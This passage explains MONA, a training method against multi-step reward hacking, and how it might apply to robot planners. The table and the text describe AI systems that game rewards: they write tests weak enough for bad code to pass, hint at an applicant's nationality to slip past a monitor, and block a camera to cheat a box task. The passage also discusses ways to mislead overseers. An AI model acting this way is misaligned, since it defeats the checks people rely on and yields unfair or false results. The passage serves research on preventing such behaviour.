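| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that poor code passes | Write better tests, and code that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
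| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push both in | Push in one box |

In the loan task, an AI monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both systems learned to avoid the penalties. The one with ordinary training still used nationality in its decisions. A robot team that trained its planner on a critic's objections could have the same problem, because the planner could learn to write plans the critic did not object to.

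The box task is the closest to robotics, although it used a small simulated grid. Heath (2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*) reports from the published data that a neural network cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA training with a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best system did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so longer ones might improve the result or bring the cheating back.

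The approval must not depend on the results of the action. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. The system again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints improved the copy's decisions. This is a problem for robotics, where simulating a plan is one of the best ways to judge it. A team using MONA could still simulate plans before executing them, but would lose much of the protection if it rewarded the planner for the simulated results.

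MONA can also reward the planner for misleading its overseer about a single step, since approval is part of the reward. It doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step either, so the steps must be small enough to judge. For a robot arm, "pick up the cup" may be a suitable step, while "clear the kitchen" could include too much that the overseer can't see, and a single joint movement would give the overseer too little information. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and in January 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

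The method also depends on what the overseer knows. An overseer who did not know which site the scientists wanted would approve of driving away before taking the panorama, and the planner would learn to do it every time.
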